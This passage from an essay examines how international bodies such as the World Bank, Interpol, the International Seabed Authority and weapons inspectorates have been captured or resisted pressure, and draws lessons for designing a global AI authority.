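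China had ranked 78th the year before and was about to fall to 85th. Its officials had repeatedly complained that the ranking ignored their reforms. After the team approved the final text for printing, aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if China's score included Hong Kong's data. Including it would have raised China to 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. The team then looked for figures it could alter with some justification and changed three, which put China back at 78th. According to a senior official, Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

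Machen and colleagues stress that they are not accusing Chinese officials of anything improper. Niepelt records in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* that Georgieva, who had become head of the IMF by the time of the inquiry, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with its findings about her. The IMF's board kept her in her post.

The World Bank's managers apparently feared for its funding, so a large member could influence its own *Doing Business* ranking without giving an order. Saudi Arabia also bought advice from the bank, some of it on improving the conditions that *Doing Business* measured. When the Saudi government was disappointed with the country's results, bank employees tried to tie these contracts more closely to the ranking. Staff later altered Saudi Arabia's data too, which moved it ahead of Jordan in the list of countries that had improved most. An AI inspectorate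 would have the same conflict of interest if it sold developers advice on passing its tests.

The inspectorate might also take years to discover the problem. According to the World Bank, nearly three years passed before employees reported the altered data internally. The bank then paused the Doing Business ranking and later ended it. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already expressed concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings. Independent researchers could have exposed the changes sooner if the bank had let them recalculate each score from the original evidence.

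### Police notices against political opponents

Interpol lets police forces in 196 countries share information, but it has no officers who can arrest anyone. At a government's request, it can publish a red notice asking police everywhere to find a suspect and hold them for possible extradition. Its constitution forbids political cases, but some governments have used red notices against their critics.

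In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and become a refugee in Australia. Bahrain had obtained a red notice against him, although Interpol does not allow notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but al-Araibi spent more than two months in detention. For well over a decade, China kept a notice in force against Dolkun Isa, a Germany-based campaigner for the Uyghur minority, until Interpol deleted it in 2018.

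These governments did not need to control Interpol, only to get a false or misleading request past its staff, who handle thousands of requests a year and depend on national police for the facts. Since 2016 a task force has checked red notices before publication, and since 2017 Interpol has had to obey the rulings of the commission that hears complaints. Governments can also send wanted messages directly to other countries, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Interpol required Russia to submit such messages for checking first.

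These reforms should catch more abuses, but people may still be arrested after Interpol deletes their names if foreign police databases still list them. A global AI authority would face a similar problem if any member could trigger an emergency shutdown of a foreign laboratory by reporting it. A government could then use false reports to delay a competitor, even if it had no influence over the inspectors.

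### Control of the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls a resource worldwide, at least on paper. Under the UN's law of the sea, nobody may mine the seabed outside national waters without its permission. That seabed makes up about half the ocean floor and contains nickel, cobalt and other metals used in batteries.

The International Seabed Authority's rules favour approval. If its expert commission recommends a mining plan, the 36-member council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of the council's interest groups. Companies need a government sponsor, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, found one in Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people. In 2021 Nauru used a treaty clause that gave the authority two years to finish its mining rules.

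Press reports in 2022 said officials at the International Seabed Authority had given a mining company data on valuable areas set aside for developing countries. The authority denied wrongdoing. Critics also accused its secretary-general, Michael Lodge, of being too close to mining companies, which he denied. When he sought another term in 2024, members instead elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34.

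The evidence of capture is weaker here than in the studies of the Security Council or whaling, because nobody has measured what the company's access achieved. The authority missed Nauru's deadline and had still not approved any commercial mining by the end of 2025. About 40 governments wanted a ban or a pause.

When The Metals Company could not get the rules it wanted from the International Seabed Authority, it turned to the United States, which has never joined the authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters, and the company applied within days. In January 2026 the American ocean agency simplified the process further by letting companies apply for exploration and mining together. The authority cannot stop a state as powerful as the United States, so its control over the seabed depends partly on whether other countries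 refuse to deal with companies that mine without its permission.

### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Some international bodies have achieved what their founders wanted. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign against smallpox, the disease was killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, which took far less vaccine than vaccinating everybody. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and donated over a billion doses, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran it.

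Hardly anyone stood to gain from smallpox surviving. One infected country could endanger all the others, so rich governments had a reason to help poor ones. The WHO could not force any country to take part, although some vaccination teams in South Asia forced individuals to accept the vaccine. The WHO has had less success with the remaining samples of the virus, which are in one American and one Russian laboratory. Its members have discussed destroying them since the 1990s, but both governments have wanted to keep theirs for research.

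The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to overcome a powerful industry. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every UN member has joined the treaty, and governments have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, fought regulation for years but accepted international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules. DuPont's self-interest helped the public in this case, as Stigler's theory allows. An AI developer might likewise support strict limits if it expected to meet them more easily than its rivals.

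The treaty's members can also tighten its limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, so no country has a veto. Members have preferred to reach agreement without voting, but a country that objects alone knows it could be outvoted.

In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, so it took independent air sampling to reveal the cheating, and air sampling cannot detect a secret AI training run.

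### Inspectors under pressure

Weapons inspectors are the closest existing equivalent to an AI inspectorate, and powerful governments have tried to use them and to remove them. During the 1990s, American intelligence officers hid listening equipment among the devices UN inspectors used in Iraq, so the inspections also helped the United States spy on the Iraqi military. The inspectors still found and destroyed many weapons, but the spying gave Iraq an argument for keeping them out.

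The International Atomic Energy Agency resisted capture by the United States in 2003, although it could not prevent the invasion of Iraq. American officials had claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly on the basis of documents about uranium from Niger. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded two weeks later and found no such evidence either. It opposed giving ElBaradei another term, but other governments supported him and he kept his job.

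José Bustani had less protection at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. He wanted to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have allowed his inspectors to work there. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and called for his dismissal. Members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but did not reinstate him.

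The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has also acted against the wishes of a powerful member. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, its ally. The following year, OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Russia had no veto in the OPCW, so it could not block the investigation there as it had in the Security Council. This is a practical advantage of having overlapping authorities, though the investigators had no power to punish anyone.

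Inspectors can also fail without pressure. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a large secret nuclear programme, some of it at the same locations. Governments then agreed on wider inspection rules, but each country can decide whether to accept them.

### What separates good bodies from poor ones

In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall compared 53 international bodies. He measured their performance using assessments by five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) and surveyed officials at all 53 about how much freedom they had in practice.

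Lall found that member governments were the main obstacle to good performance, whereas earlier scholars had often blamed officials who pursue their own interests. Governments create a body for a shared purpose, but once it exists, each has a reason to use it for national ends. Officials who want bigger budgets or more influence often do best when the body does its job well. Bodies with more freedom from governments in practice therefore performed better. Independence written into a charter was not enough, because governments can find ways around it.

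The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization are both UN food bodies. Each has nearly every country as a member, a governing board that members elect for three years, and about 4,000 full-time staff. Yet among the 50 bodies for which Lall compared British and Australian ratings, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average and the Food and Agriculture Organization the fifth-lowest.

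Lall attributes an international body's independence in practice partly to alliances with groups outside government, such as charities and companies, which can defend it when a member state interferes. Work that is too technical for governments to control closely also helps. His later book adds that bodies whose work is discreet gain independence more easily, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory why international institutions fail*. AI regulation would be technical, but it could hardly be discreet with so much money and military power at stake. An alliance with AI companies could also let the industry interfere in place of governments.

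The finding has limits. Lall's data compare bodies at roughly one point in time, so it is hard to rule out that governments leave a body alone because it performs well. Rich donors also made the assessments, and they have their own ideas of good performance. Many of the bodies deliver aid or services. If the World Food Programme misuses its freedom, governments can stop paying for it. An independent authority that could switch off the world's AI would be much harder to correct.

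### One AI body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade and environmental treaties to compare one main AI body with a patchwork of separate ones. The main body it considers is an umbrella organisation like the one for trade, not a world government.

They found two clear advantages in centralising, one of which is political weight. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental bodies had no comparable leader and sometimes worked against one another. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members did not agree to phase these down until 2016.

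The other advantage of a single body is efficiency, because it needs only one secretariat and one team of AI experts, who are scarce. Poor countries and campaign groups can also follow its meetings more easily than a dozen meetings in different cities, whereas powerful governments and companies can afford to send people everywhere. Cihon and colleagues accept that a single body gives lobbyists one convenient target, but several separate bodies may favour the lobbyists with the most money.

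Centralised bodies are slow to create and to change. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38 per cent cut. AI might change beyond recognition during negotiations that long. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central body might break down under a problem its founders did not foresee. If it fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in later and better proposals. If it survives but achieves little, it may stand in the way of those proposals.

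A single member has disabled a central part of the World Trade Organization, a powerful central body. The WTO's highest court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing government could then avoid a final ruling by appealing to a court that could not hear the case. The European Union, China and other members set up a substitute in 2020, but it covers only the countries that join. They could do this only because they were free to make their own arrangements.

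Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body with a manageable set of tasks could be better than a patchwork, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. Instead of centralising at once, they suggest monitoring whether the existing bodies conflict, cooperate and fill gaps, and designing any central body with regular renegotiation or expiry dates. Governments have created more AI bodies since 2020, including the UN panel and dialogue, but none has enough power to test this advice.

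### From weak bodies to a strong one

The pressure on a strong AI authority would probably be much greater than these cases suggest. An extra $45 million a year was enough to interest countries with one vote in fifteen and no veto. A licence to release a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars to its developer, and control of superintelligence would be worth far more. Most of the measured influence came from governments, but companies would have stronger reasons to compete with them for influence over an AI authority than over the Security Council.

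But some of these bodies were easy to influence because they were weak. The World Bank needed capital from the countries it ranked, and Interpol depended on national police for information. An authority with a guaranteed income and its own investigators could resist such pressure more easily. It could also ignore justified complaints more easily, whereas member states could have removed ElBaradei or Bustani for real misconduct.

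The weakness of these bodies also limited the damage that capture did. Police can refuse to act on a red notice, and investors can consult other measures of a country's business climate. Japan and The Metals Company used the same freedom to escape rules they disliked, which supporters of a strong AI authority want to prevent. An authority strong enough to prevent such escapes would also take this freedom from the people it harmed.

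The successes are encouraging mainly for narrow tasks whose results outsiders can check. Doctors could count smallpox cases, and scientists could measure CFCs in the air without any treaty body's permission. Inspectors could count AI chips similarly, but judging whether a model is safe leaves more room for the kind of adjustments that raised China's ranking.

Nobody knows how common capture is among international bodies, because researchers have mostly studied the ones they already suspected. The International Atomic Energy Agency's record is useful for judging an AI body that would only report what it finds, but much less useful for judging one that could also shut down laboratories. No international body has ever owned a technology as dangerous as superintelligence might be.
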